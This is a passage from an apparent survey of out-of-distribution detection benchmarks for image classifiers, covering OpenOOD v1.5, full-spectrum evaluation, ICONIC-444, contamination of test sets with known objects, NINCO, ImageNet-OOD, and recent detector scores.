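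From the remaining classes they selected an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 each, using distance in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree and supplies ImageNet's classes. The hard classes are close to the ImageNet-1K classes in the tree, and the easy ones are further away. This defines "near" and "far" without relying on any detector's performance. But because the tree is based on meaning, classes on separate branches can look alike, such as dolphins (mammals) and sharks (fish).

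The full benchmark also includes specialised sets of birds, cars and aircraft, in which some classes are ID and others are OOD. Most later ImageNet papers use only the hard half of the ImageNet portion, known as SSB-hard.

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to detect new classes better. Across several types of network, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 on both. This suggests that training a better classifier might achieve part of the progress credited to new detectors.

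### OpenOOD: one protocol for many sets

With so many sets available, researchers chose different combinations and reimplemented each other's detectors, with inconsistent results. On two BiT networks, for example, Huang and Li's results for the Mahalanobis score average 59% AUROC over iNaturalist and Textures, while those in the ViM paper imply an average of about 91%. The two evaluations may have used different images or settings, but the 32-point gap is larger than the difference between most competing detectors.

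*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put more than 30 methods into one codebase so that researchers could run them under the same conditions. The first version relied mostly on small images, and some methods trained on example anomalies from the same categories as the test anomalies. Zhang and colleagues point out that this overlap turns OOD detection into ordinary classification. They corrected it in OpenOOD v1.5 (first posted in 2023, revised in 2024) and ran nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K.

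For ImageNet-1K, they split the standard validation images into 45,000 for testing and 5,000 for tuning. The OOD test sets fall into two groups:

- near-OOD: SSB-hard, with 49,000 images, and NINCO, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images
- far-OOD: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O

Each group's main result is the average AUROC over its sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite being about an eighth of its size. ImageNet-O, SUN, Places and Species aren't part of the ImageNet-1K test. The suite also covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes.

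Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as how many neighbours to compare or how many activations to remove. OpenOOD tries different values and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which includes 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. Those images come from the same Flickr collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, and none come from the near-OOD sources, so the protocol may favour settings that work on far-OOD images.

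Zhang and colleagues also run a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit results. Their evaluation tool loads a pretrained network and runs it on all the OOD sets with a few lines of code, so researchers with a new detector no longer need to build their own comparison.

### No detector wins throughout

The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, of five post-hoc detectors from the 2024 version of OpenOOD v1.5. The network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

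| Detector | How it works | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | takes the top probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KNN | measures distance to the nearest training features | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ViM | combines energy with the residual | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | clips large activations before scoring | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
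| ASH | removes most activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it's almost 13 points behind MSP on near-OOD images. The order also changes within ImageNet-1K, where ViM beats MSP by more than seven points on the far group but trails it by about four on the near group. A developer who had tested ViM only on OpenImage-O, the test set introduced with it, would have no reason to expect it to trail MSP on the near group.

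Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of a clear winner partly on inconsistent testing in earlier work, and suspect that developers also concentrated on far-OOD images. Replacing MSP with ASH improves the far-OOD result by 10.5 points but the near-OOD result by only 2.2. Their best near-OOD result, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each training image.

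Detection performance also depends on the type of network. ASH and ReAct did much worse on vision transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis score improved. The two transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested classified about 81% of ID images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50, but were no better overall at OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because most post-hoc detectors were designed for convolutional networks. The link that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and detection therefore doesn't hold reliably across different types of network.

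MOS also lost its 11-point lead over the MSP baseline. On ImageNet-1K, its AUROC was 72.9% on near-OOD images and 82.8% on far-OOD ones, both below MSP's. This isn't an exact replication, because the network was different from the one in the original paper and slightly less accurate than the standard ResNet-50.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

All of these results use clean photographs as the ID data. Full-spectrum evaluation adds covariate-shifted images of known classes, such as a blurred photo of a dog, and a detector loses credit for rejecting them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposed the idea in 2022 because earlier tests either left such images out or counted them as OOD.

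OpenOOD v1.5 adds shifted images from three sources:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The test uses 10,000 images spread over the 75 combinations.
- ImageNet-R shows 200 of the ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings and toys.
- ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs of the 1,000 classes, collected in the same way as the originals.

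Suppose a detector gives three clean ID images scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two OOD images scores of 0.6 and 0.4. The ID image scores higher in all six ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 100%. Adding two blurred ID images with scores of 0.5 and 0.3, while keeping the same OOD images, brings the total to ten pairs. The blurred image at 0.5 scores higher than only one of the OOD images, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than neither. The ID image now scores higher in seven of the ten pairs, so the AUROC falls to 70%.

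On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC in the full-spectrum setting. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best full-spectrum near-OOD result was 69.7%, from AugMix combined with SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

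These averages understate the problem because nearly half of the ID images are clean. The ID set has 45,000 clean images and 50,000 shifted ones, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. MSP's overall AUROC of 60.8% implies an AUROC of about 47% on the shifted images alone. MSP therefore gives a shifted image of a known object a lower in-distribution score than a near-OOD image slightly more than half the time.

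The ImageNet-OOD study by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Modern detectors were better at flagging ImageNet-R images, which show known classes, than images of new classes, even when the two were about equally similar to the training data. These detectors respond in large part to changes in appearance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a detector called SEM as a possible remedy. SEM uses low-level statistics to estimate how unusual an image's style is, then uses that estimate to cancel the style component of a score based on deeper features.

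Covariate shift is routine in deployment. A camera gets dirty, the light changes, or someone replaces the lens. A detector threshold that accepts 95% of clean images may accept far fewer on a foggy morning. The system would then keep stopping or calling for help in front of objects it was trained to recognise. Operators might loosen the threshold in response, which would let through more of the truly unknown objects.

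There are also reasons to reject some shifted images. In the nightfall example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, the system's performance is likely to get worse, so a warning would be useful. In OpenOOD, the ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.2% on the clean images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ID set, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. Perfect full-spectrum detection would accept all the shifted images, and the system would act on a wrong label for about two-thirds of them. Full-spectrum AUROC measures whether a detector is robust to changes in appearance, but an engineer would also want to know whether the classifier is still accurate on the changed images.

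### ICONIC-444: a sorting machine as the source

Almost all of these sets consist of photographs researchers found in existing collections. Some recent projects design a set around a particular task instead. *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025) introduced Open-Insects for finding undescribed species, on the grounds that ImageNet-derived sets lack the fine distinctions and many rare classes of real biodiversity data.

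Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger made their own images for *ICONIC-444* (January 2026), using a prototype industrial sorting machine that drops small objects past a high-resolution camera against a blue background. The dataset has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, of which 387 are foods, such as nuts, grains and pasta, and 57 are other materials, such as glass and stones.

The labels come mainly from how the team handled the objects, so they don't depend on anyone recognising an object in a photograph. The team sourced each material separately, ran one class through the machine at a time, and cleaned the machine between runs. Software then flagged suspicious images for a person to check.

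They defined four ID tasks: 7 classes of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 undamaged foods. For each task, other foods are near-OOD and non-food objects are far-OOD. An "extreme" group uses pictures from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places and Textures, which are meant to be easy here although they serve as a serious test elsewhere. A synthetic group imitates camera failures and corrupted files.

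Krumpl and colleagues also report FPR99, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when it accepts 99% of ID images. A plant sorting a million good almonds would throw away 50,000 at the usual 95% acceptance rate and only 10,000 at 99%.

In tests on ICONIC-444 with two types of network, GRAM ranked first of 22 post-hoc detectors by average FPR99. GRAM looks for unusual correlations between features in the network's intermediate layers. The two versions of ASH came 17th and 21st. In OpenOOD v1.5, ASH led the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K and GRAM was near the bottom, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7%. The smaller networks in the ICONIC-444 tests probably don't explain the reversal, because ASH also beat GRAM easily on ImageNet-200, where OpenOOD v1.5 also used a small network, ResNet-18.

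One explanation, from Krumpl and colleagues, is that when images show a single object on a single background under constant lighting, a network's features for each class form tight clusters, which helps detectors that look for unusual features. ImageNet photographs vary much more, and developers often design methods like ASH using ImageNet.

Even GRAM wasn't reliable enough for the sorting machine. Its average AUROC was 95.5%, but at the 99% setting it accepted 37% of non-food objects and 55% of other foods. On the almond task, with a ResNet-18 and the looser 95% setting, it accepted 58% of cigarette butts and 91% of wood pellets.

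ICONIC-444 has clean labels but limited variety. Every image comes from the same camera setup, so results on it apply most directly to similar machines and are weaker evidence about photographs of cluttered scenes. The table compares it with the other sets; the last column refers to the ImageNet-1K test in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Set | Source | Size | How its creators selected the images | Main use | OpenOOD group |
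|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 2,000 images | confidence filter, then by hand | confident errors | not included |
| OpenImage-O | Flickr photographs | 17,632 images | people checked each image | broad range of subjects | far |
| iNaturalist | species photographs | 10,000 images | 110 plant classes chosen by hand | unfamiliar plants | far |
| SUN | scene photographs | 10,000 images | 50 categories chosen by hand | natural scenes | not included |
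| Places | scene photographs | 10,000 images | 50 categories chosen by hand | scenes, much like SUN | not included |
| Textures | surface close-ups | 5,640 images | whole collection | patterns without objects | far |
| Species | iNaturalist website | over 700,000 images | species outside ImageNet-21K | models trained on ImageNet-21K | not included |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K-P | 1,000 classes | far from ID classes in WordNet | new classes in a familiar style | not included |
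| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K-P | 49,000 images in OpenOOD | close to ID classes in WordNet | similar classes in a familiar style | near |
| NINCO | several collections | 5,879 images | people checked the images | clean labels | near |
| ICONIC-444 | sorting machine | 3.1 million images, ID and OOD | one material at a time | fine distinctions in a fixed setting | separate benchmark |

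## How much of a score comes from flaws in the test images?

Several of the standard OOD sets contain many photographs of things that an ImageNet-1K classifier has learned to recognise. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each set and found objects from the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures, 20.2% from ImageNet-O and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. These rates leave out images they couldn't decide on, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

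This contamination usually makes a detector look worse than it is, but differences in style between the ID and OOD photographs can make it look better.

### How known objects get into an OOD set

In categorical contamination, a whole class in the OOD set overlaps with an ID class. For example, Places has a "hayfield" category, and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. The largest group in the Species dataset is fungi, most of which fit the ImageNet-1K class "mushroom".

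Incidental contamination occurs when a category is new but a particular photograph in it also shows a known object. "Sky" is not an ImageNet-1K class, but some pictures of the sky contain an airplane, which is a known class. Similarly, the "striped" category in Textures includes many zebras. Checking category names can remove much of the categorical contamination but none of the incidental contamination.

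A fifth of the sampled ImageNet-O pictures showed ID objects, even though every picture in the dataset had been checked by eye. Some of the overlap is between the classes themselves. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, point out that ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class. The confidence filter probably raised the share of pictures with ID objects, because a ResNet-50 is often confident about a known class when the picture does show one.

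The audit counts an image as ID if any ID object is visible, even in the background. One example is a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that has no ImageNet-1K class, with oranges behind it. A safety engineer might well want a detector to flag this picture, because its main subject is unknown. The published contamination rates include images with ID objects only in the background, so they are somewhat too high for anyone who defines OOD by the main subject. The hayfield images count as contamination under either definition.

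### Why a better model can get a worse score

Bitterwolf and colleagues used the flying fox image to compare a vision transformer with a weaker ResNet-50. Both models used MSP, and both accepted an image if its top probability was at least 38%, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The transformer recognised the oranges with a probability above the threshold, so it accepted the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. The ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with a probability below the threshold, so it rejected the image, and the benchmark counted this as a correct detection. The same thing happened with a photograph of a desert road, where only the transformer recognised a pole beside the road.

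Suppose 20 of the 100 images in an OOD test set show known objects. Two models each wrongly accept 10 of the 80 images that are truly OOD. The better model also recognises and accepts 18 of the 20 known objects, while the weaker one recognises and accepts only 8. The benchmark counts these as errors too, so the better model has an error rate of 28% and the weaker one 18%, although they are equally good at rejecting unknown objects.

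The team also measured how much real scores change when the contaminated images are removed. The table shows results for MSP on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. All figures are percentages, and the FPR95 columns refer to the audited samples.

| Set | Images showing ID objects | FPR95 before cleaning | FPR95 after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 59.5 | 39.9 |
| Species | 57.0 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
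| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

Contamination caused a large part of the measured error on Places and Species. The effect was especially large for the Mahalanobis score, whose FPR95 on Species fell from 49.5% to 16.3% after cleaning. Cleaning also made the detectors easier to tell apart. On Places, Mahalanobis's lead over MSP grew from 1.2 to 7.9 points.

On this network, MSP's FPR95 was almost 33 points higher on ImageNet-O than on OpenImage-O before cleaning and about 27 points higher afterwards, so contamination explains only about six points of the gap.

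### The lowest error rate a detector can reach

Contamination also limits how good a score can get. Let p be the share of the "OOD" images that are really ID, and suppose the detector accepts these as often as it accepts other ID images. At the FPR95 threshold, that is 95% of the time. A perfect detector would reject every image that is truly OOD, so its measured error would be

$$\text{FPR95}_{\min} = 0.95\,p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = 0.95\,p$$

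This gives about 19% for ImageNet-O and 4.7% for OpenImage-O. A better detector would not bring the measured error below these levels unless it rejected known objects more often than usual.

AUROC has a matching upper limit. If the contaminating images score like other ID images, a random ID image scores higher than one of them only half the time. The perfect detector wins all the other comparisons, so the highest possible AUROC is 1 − p/2. The table applies both formulas to the audit's rates, in per cent:

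| Set | Images showing ID objects | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 71.5 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 50.7 | 73.3 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 79.2 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 89.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 97.6 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 2.4 | 98.8 |

The figure for SSB-hard matters most for current results because this set makes up half of the near-OOD average in OpenOOD v1.5. Even with 100% on the other half, the average could not exceed about 90%. The best near-OOD result in that paper, 82.2%, is therefore about 8 points below the maximum, rather than nearly 18.

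These limits are estimates from a sample of about 400 images, with a 95% margin of error of roughly four percentage points for ImageNet-O and two for OpenImage-O. The lowest FPR95 is therefore somewhere between 15% and 23% for ImageNet-O and between 3% and 7% for OpenImage-O. These ranges account for sampling error, but not for disagreement about what the images show.

The assumption about acceptance rates adds more uncertainty. It is fairly accurate for MSP on Species, where the results before and after cleaning imply that the transformer accepted about 85% of the images with known objects. The same calculation gives about 75% for Mahalanobis.

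On OpenImage-O, MSP does not seem to have accepted 95% of the contaminating images with this network, as assumed. If it had, removing them would have lowered its FPR95 from 35.2% to about 32%, but it rose slightly to 36.1%. This is probably because of the weakness in the labelling, which left in mostly known objects that classifiers tend to miss. Contamination therefore made almost no difference to this detector's score, but it would affect the score of a future model that recognised those objects.

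The assumption fails by a wider margin on Textures. The creators of OpenImage-O tested their detectors on a version of Textures without four overlapping categories, but the audit still found ID objects in 20.0% of its images. Under that assumption, the highest AUROC should be 90%, yet the residual, the feature-based part of ViM, reached 97.7% with the BiT network. Even if it separated all the clean images perfectly, it could score that high only by ranking the contaminated images as less familiar than ordinary ID images in at least 88% of comparisons. It must have treated most close-ups of known objects as OOD, so its high score came partly from reacting to how the pictures looked.

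### NINCO, a set without known objects

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to fix this problem. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Species supplied 35 of the classes, and the rest came from collections of food, household objects and scenes, or from the web. The researchers inspected every image themselves instead of hiring labellers, so that they could research each class and decide difficult cases consistently.

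The team counted an image as OOD only if it matched none of the names listed for any ImageNet-1K class, even when a class's names differed in meaning. One class is labelled both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus", the scientific name of the Bornean species alone. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first name, so the team didn't count it as OOD. Northern elephant seals did count as OOD because, unlike sea lions, they have no external ears. The team also discarded ambiguous pictures and those in which the labelled object wasn't visible, such as photographs of animal tracks.

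The people checking each image could see the five in-distribution classes that a vision transformer ranked highest for it. Their checks therefore have the same weakness as OpenImage-O's labelling, though to a lesser degree.

They recommend reporting results class by class, because acceptance rates varied widely between classes in their own tests. Their best combination, the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 27.5% of the OOD images on average across the classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP on the same network. But the rate was 3% for silver-haired bats and 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which the network mistook for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels.

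The fur seals are a hard case, but the pictures contain enough information to recognise them. A similar transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes, which include "fur seal", named them correctly 92% of the time. The errors on donuts are less understandable, since few people would confuse donuts with bagels.

The best detector for this transformer also changed, from ViM on the older sets to Mahalanobis on NINCO. On the cleaned samples of the older sets, the two tied with an average FPR95 of 22.4%. This suggests that contamination accounts for part of the change in ranking and NINCO's different subjects for the rest.

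NINCO comes with 17 unit tests, each a set of 400 synthetic images that any detector should reject. They include plain black or white images, coloured stripes and various kinds of noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual threshold. A real camera can produce plain black or white images when it breaks or something covers the lens.

Many detectors fail some of the tests, and ViM and Mahalanobis each failed several on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, both accepted every black, white and grey image. MSP rejected all of these but accepted 60.5% of the images with horizontal stripes. Even on the transformer that did best on NINCO, ViM accepted every white image, although Mahalanobis passed all 17 tests. A detector that uses cosine similarity to compare an image's features with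 each class average did better, failing several tests on only seven networks.

Some methods that did well on natural photographs were among the worst on blank frames. An engineer would need to repeat both kinds of test on the exact network in use.

### ImageNet-OOD: new objects in a familiar style

Removing known objects doesn't remove differences in source. More than half of NINCO's classes come from iNaturalist photographs, which people take and upload for a different purpose than the web pictures in ImageNet. To reduce such differences, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet's own source. They started with a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K and removed classes in several stages:

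1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, together with all broader and narrower terms in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed every living thing, because WordNet's categories for these overlap in ways that its tree doesn't record. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree doesn't link the two.
3. They removed classes that a model might reasonably see as a variation on something it knows. A model trained to tell dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and for that model a cat is arguably a familiar animal with an unfamiliar look.
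4. They checked the remaining classes by eye and dropped those that people can't reliably tell apart from an ID class, such as the viola, which looks like a violin.

The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes, with subjects ranging from fried eggs to capacitors. The team ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows the average AUROC for seven of them, in per cent, and the gain over MSP in percentage points:

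| Detector | OpenImage-O | Gain over MSP | ImageNet-OOD | Gain over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | – | 79.8 | – |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | +3.3 | 80.5 | +0.7 |
| Largest cosine | 85.8 | +1.2 | 80.7 | +0.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | +4.3 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ASH | 90.1 | +5.5 | 79.5 | −0.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | −1.9 | 63.4 | −16.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | −8.6 | 64.8 | −15.0 |

On OpenImage-O, the best detector beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest gain was less than one point, and ASH scored slightly below MSP. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors help very little when the images differ mainly in class.

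The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of source, because the two sets also contain different subjects. ImageNet-OOD has no plants or animals. It was also harder for MSP, so some of the gains might have shrunk on any harder set.

Two further experiments support the explanation more directly. In one, the team counted drawings of known objects as ID and ImageNet-OOD photographs as OOD. A detector that responded only to the class would score the drawings as more familiar than the photographs. MSP did so in 46.4% of comparisons and ViM in 31.8%, so ViM usually scored a drawing of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one.

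In the other experiment, they ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should score about 50% on any set. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred images as OOD more often than chance and ranked noisy images as especially familiar. The scores depended on simple pixel properties unrelated to whether a class was known.

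NINCO provides a partial check on the main result. With a ResNet-50, the largest logit (81.5% AUROC) and ViM (81.3%) again did not improve on MSP (81.5%), but the largest cosine gained more than three points. With the pretrained transformer, Mahalanobis reached 95.0%, compared with 87.2% for MSP. Yang and colleagues tested no transformers, so their finding holds for convolutional networks and may not extend to the models on which feature-based detectors do best. Part of the transformer's advantage could also come from the iNaturalist style of many NINCO photographs.

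Neither repaired set has replaced the older ones. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a new detector on ImageNet-O as well as NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. They describe the classes in all three as separate from the in-distribution classes, which isn't quite true of ImageNet-O.

### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

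The detectors in those tests were set up without OOD images, apart from any used to choose a setting. Other methods fit a rule to examples of OOD data, for instance to combine several scores into one. The usual check is to fit the rule on half of an OOD dataset and test it on the other half. This catches a rule that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset.

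In the October 2026 preprint *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang measured the difference by withholding whole datasets. They fitted each rule twice, once using half of the dataset on which they later tested it, and once using only the other OOD datasets in the benchmark. They call the drop in AUROC from the first fit to the second "inflation", because a detector in use will receive OOD images from sources that nobody used to fit it.

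The baseline, a score that requires no fitting, averaged 89.1% over 11 ImageNet networks. A linear rule fitted to the networks' features reached 98.9% under the usual check but only 91.7% on datasets not used to fit it, so about three-quarters of its apparent 9.8-point gain was specific to the dataset. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of rule fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, six points below the score that requires no fitting.

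The inflation depended more on whether a rule's inputs showed which class an image resembled than on the number of parameters. Lee and Kang gave one rule the image's distance to every class in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. Sorting hides which distance belongs to which class, and it reduced the inflation on every network. When they enlarged a small network with 13 fixed inputs until it had about 540,000 parameters, the inflation rose by only 1.6 points.

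For example, a rule fitted to the iNaturalist plant pictures could learn that closeness to a flower class means OOD, because those pictures might lie closer to ImageNet's flower classes than most ID images do. The rule would then work well on more iNaturalist plants, but closeness to a flower class wouldn't help identify a woven texture as OOD. Fitting the rule on a wider range of datasets helps. Inflation kept falling as Lee and Kang added datasets, but some remained after they had added all the ones they had.

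They found no inflation when they followed the most common practice, which is to tune a single constant on the validation images that OpenOOD provides for this purpose. This eases the concern about those images sharing a source with OpenImage-O. But the test used only one formula, and it doesn't address the problem that Yang and colleagues found. A detector with no fitted parts can still respond to blur or drawing style, and withholding a dataset would not change that.

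### An audit that found little leakage

A test can also be flawed because it labels as OOD a class that the model was trained on. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) found this flaw in a set of scanned documents, though most of the benchmarks it audited were free of it. On the scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The test labelled memos as OOD, but the detector correctly scored them as familiar, since both the model's training data and the examples used to fit the detector included memos. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and fitted everything again, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

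When this kind of leakage occurs, a classifier given the labels can separate the supposed OOD class almost perfectly, because the model has learned that class, but no ordinary detector gets an AUROC above 65%. Balachandran tested this pattern as a sign of leakage on 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean cases. The test caught 18 of the leaks and wrongly flagged one clean case.

The alarm went off for one of 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran attributes this to the similarity of the two datasets and concludes that the usual practice of taking ID and OOD images from different datasets doesn't cause the leak. The evidence is less direct for ImageNet-1K, because the networks used to validate the alarm had been fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

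The result doesn't conflict with the contamination rates for Places or ImageNet-O. Balachandran looked for trained classes in the data used to fit a detector, while Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for known objects in the test photographs. A benchmark can therefore pass Balachandran's check and still wrongly count a hayfield as an unknown object.

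## How well do detectors do now, and are the benchmarks still hard?

The best detectors now wrongly accept about 6% of OpenImage-O and 18% of ImageNet-O when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026 preprint). Both figures are close to the contamination floors, the error rates that even a perfect detector would have because some test images contain known objects. The preprint, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, also introduces a much harder set, on which the same network accepts 65% of the images it should reject.

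### Current scores

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters, and reported the best result for each test set. The table gives these results as FPR95 in per cent, alongside the best result for a ResNet-50 and the floors. The last column gives EVA02-L's results on the small samples from which the NINCO team had removed every picture of a known object.

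| Set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | Contamination floor | EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 16.9 | – | – |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 12.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 18.8 | – | – |
| Textures | 33.7 | 21.2 | 24.3 | 9.7 |
| Places | 64.9 | 25.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 |
| SSB-easy | 67.6 | 30.0 | 50.7 | 7.3 |
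| SSB-hard | 73.1 | 33.1 | 39.5 | 24.0 |
| Species | 63.7 | 40.2 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 65.0 | – | – |

EVA02-L is below the floor on seven of the eight sets that have one. That is possible because the floor assumes that a detector accepts known objects in the OOD set as often as it accepts other ID images. On ImageNet-O, the same detector gave the best result before and after cleaning, so its actual acceptance rate for known objects, a, can be estimated. Known objects appear in 20.2% of the pictures, so

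$$0.202\,a + 0.798 \times 12.3\% = 18.0\%$$

which gives a ≈ 41%. The detector rejected more than half of the pictures that show something from the 1,000 classes, and the benchmark counted those rejections as successes. Some are defensible, since the known object may be a detail in the background.

Neither set therefore leaves much room to measure further improvement. A new detector could lower its error on the full ImageNet-O by rejecting even more known objects, and the score wouldn't distinguish this from real progress. The cleaned samples show that real errors remain, but the samples are small. The 12.3% on ImageNet-O is 38 images out of 309, and the 4.3% on OpenImage-O is 16 out of 368. A two-point difference between detectors would be only six or seven images.

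NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are cleaner and larger, and EVA02-L still accepts about one in six of their images as in-distribution. All of these sets remain hard for a ResNet-50, which has about a twelfth as many parameters as EVA02-L.

### Choosing a detector after seeing the results

Rozumnyi and colleagues scored all 21 detectors on each set, then picked the best one for that set. A deployed system has to use one detector for every input, and its developers have to choose that detector without testing it on the unknown objects the system will meet.

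Choosing the best detector for each set in hindsight seems to have helped only a little for EVA02-L. One detector, Mahalanobis++, was best on OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. The best results for each of the five sets in OpenOOD v1.5 average 15.6%. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, got 17.7% on the same sets with that detector alone, on what appears to be the same network. The two teams used slightly different ID images, so the two-point gap is only a rough estimate of the benefit.

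A detector that works well on one network can fail on another. ASH led the post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K in the 2024 OpenOOD results, which used a ResNet-50, but in Müller and Hein's tests on EVA02-L, a version of ASH accepted 91.0% of OOD images on average. Results can differ even between networks with the same architecture. ReAct accepted 30.8% of OOD images on the ResNet-50 in *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) and 99.4% on Müller and Hein's ResNet-50. Most of that gap probably comes from how each network was trained, because it is too large to be explained mainly by the different test sets.

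Lee and Kang say that tuning one constant on a separate validation set is safe, but they didn't test whether choosing among 21 detectors that way is also safe.

Researchers are still improving the ResNet-50 results. Catalyst multiplies an existing score by a factor computed from the network's last feature maps. It computes this factor before the network averages each map over the image, so it can use information that averaging discards, such as the map's strongest response. Combined with ReAct, it had an average FPR95 of 17.0% over four common OOD sets, compared with 21.9% for the best earlier method tested and 64.8% for MSP. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) report a smaller average gain of 2.3 points for a detector based on how sharply the network's energy score curves around an image's features.

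An average of 17% needs the same caution as the EVA02-L results. Two of the usual four sets, Places and Textures, have floors high enough to put the average above 20% on their own. A detector with a lower average is probably rejecting many photographs of known objects.

### Feature normalisation

Mahalanobis++ fixes a weakness of the distance-based Mahalanobis score. On NINCO, Müller and Hein found that the original score had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with another, SwinV2-B, even though the latter was the more accurate classifier. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. The score assumes that the features of every class form a cloud of the same shape, but in SwinV2-B the lengths varied far more than this assumption allows, both between classes and within them.

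Suppose a network has two features, its two class averages are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and distances count equally in every direction. A clear photograph of the first class might produce the features (20, 1), and an unknown object might produce (2, 2). The squared distance to the nearest average is 101 for the known object and 68 for the unknown one, so the detector wrongly rates the unknown object as more familiar, only because its feature vector is short.

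The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the class averages, the covariance matrix and the score:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}$$

The class averages in the example then lie near (1, 0) and (0, 1). The known object's squared distance falls to about 0.003 and the unknown object's to 0.59, so the known object has the smaller distance, as it should.

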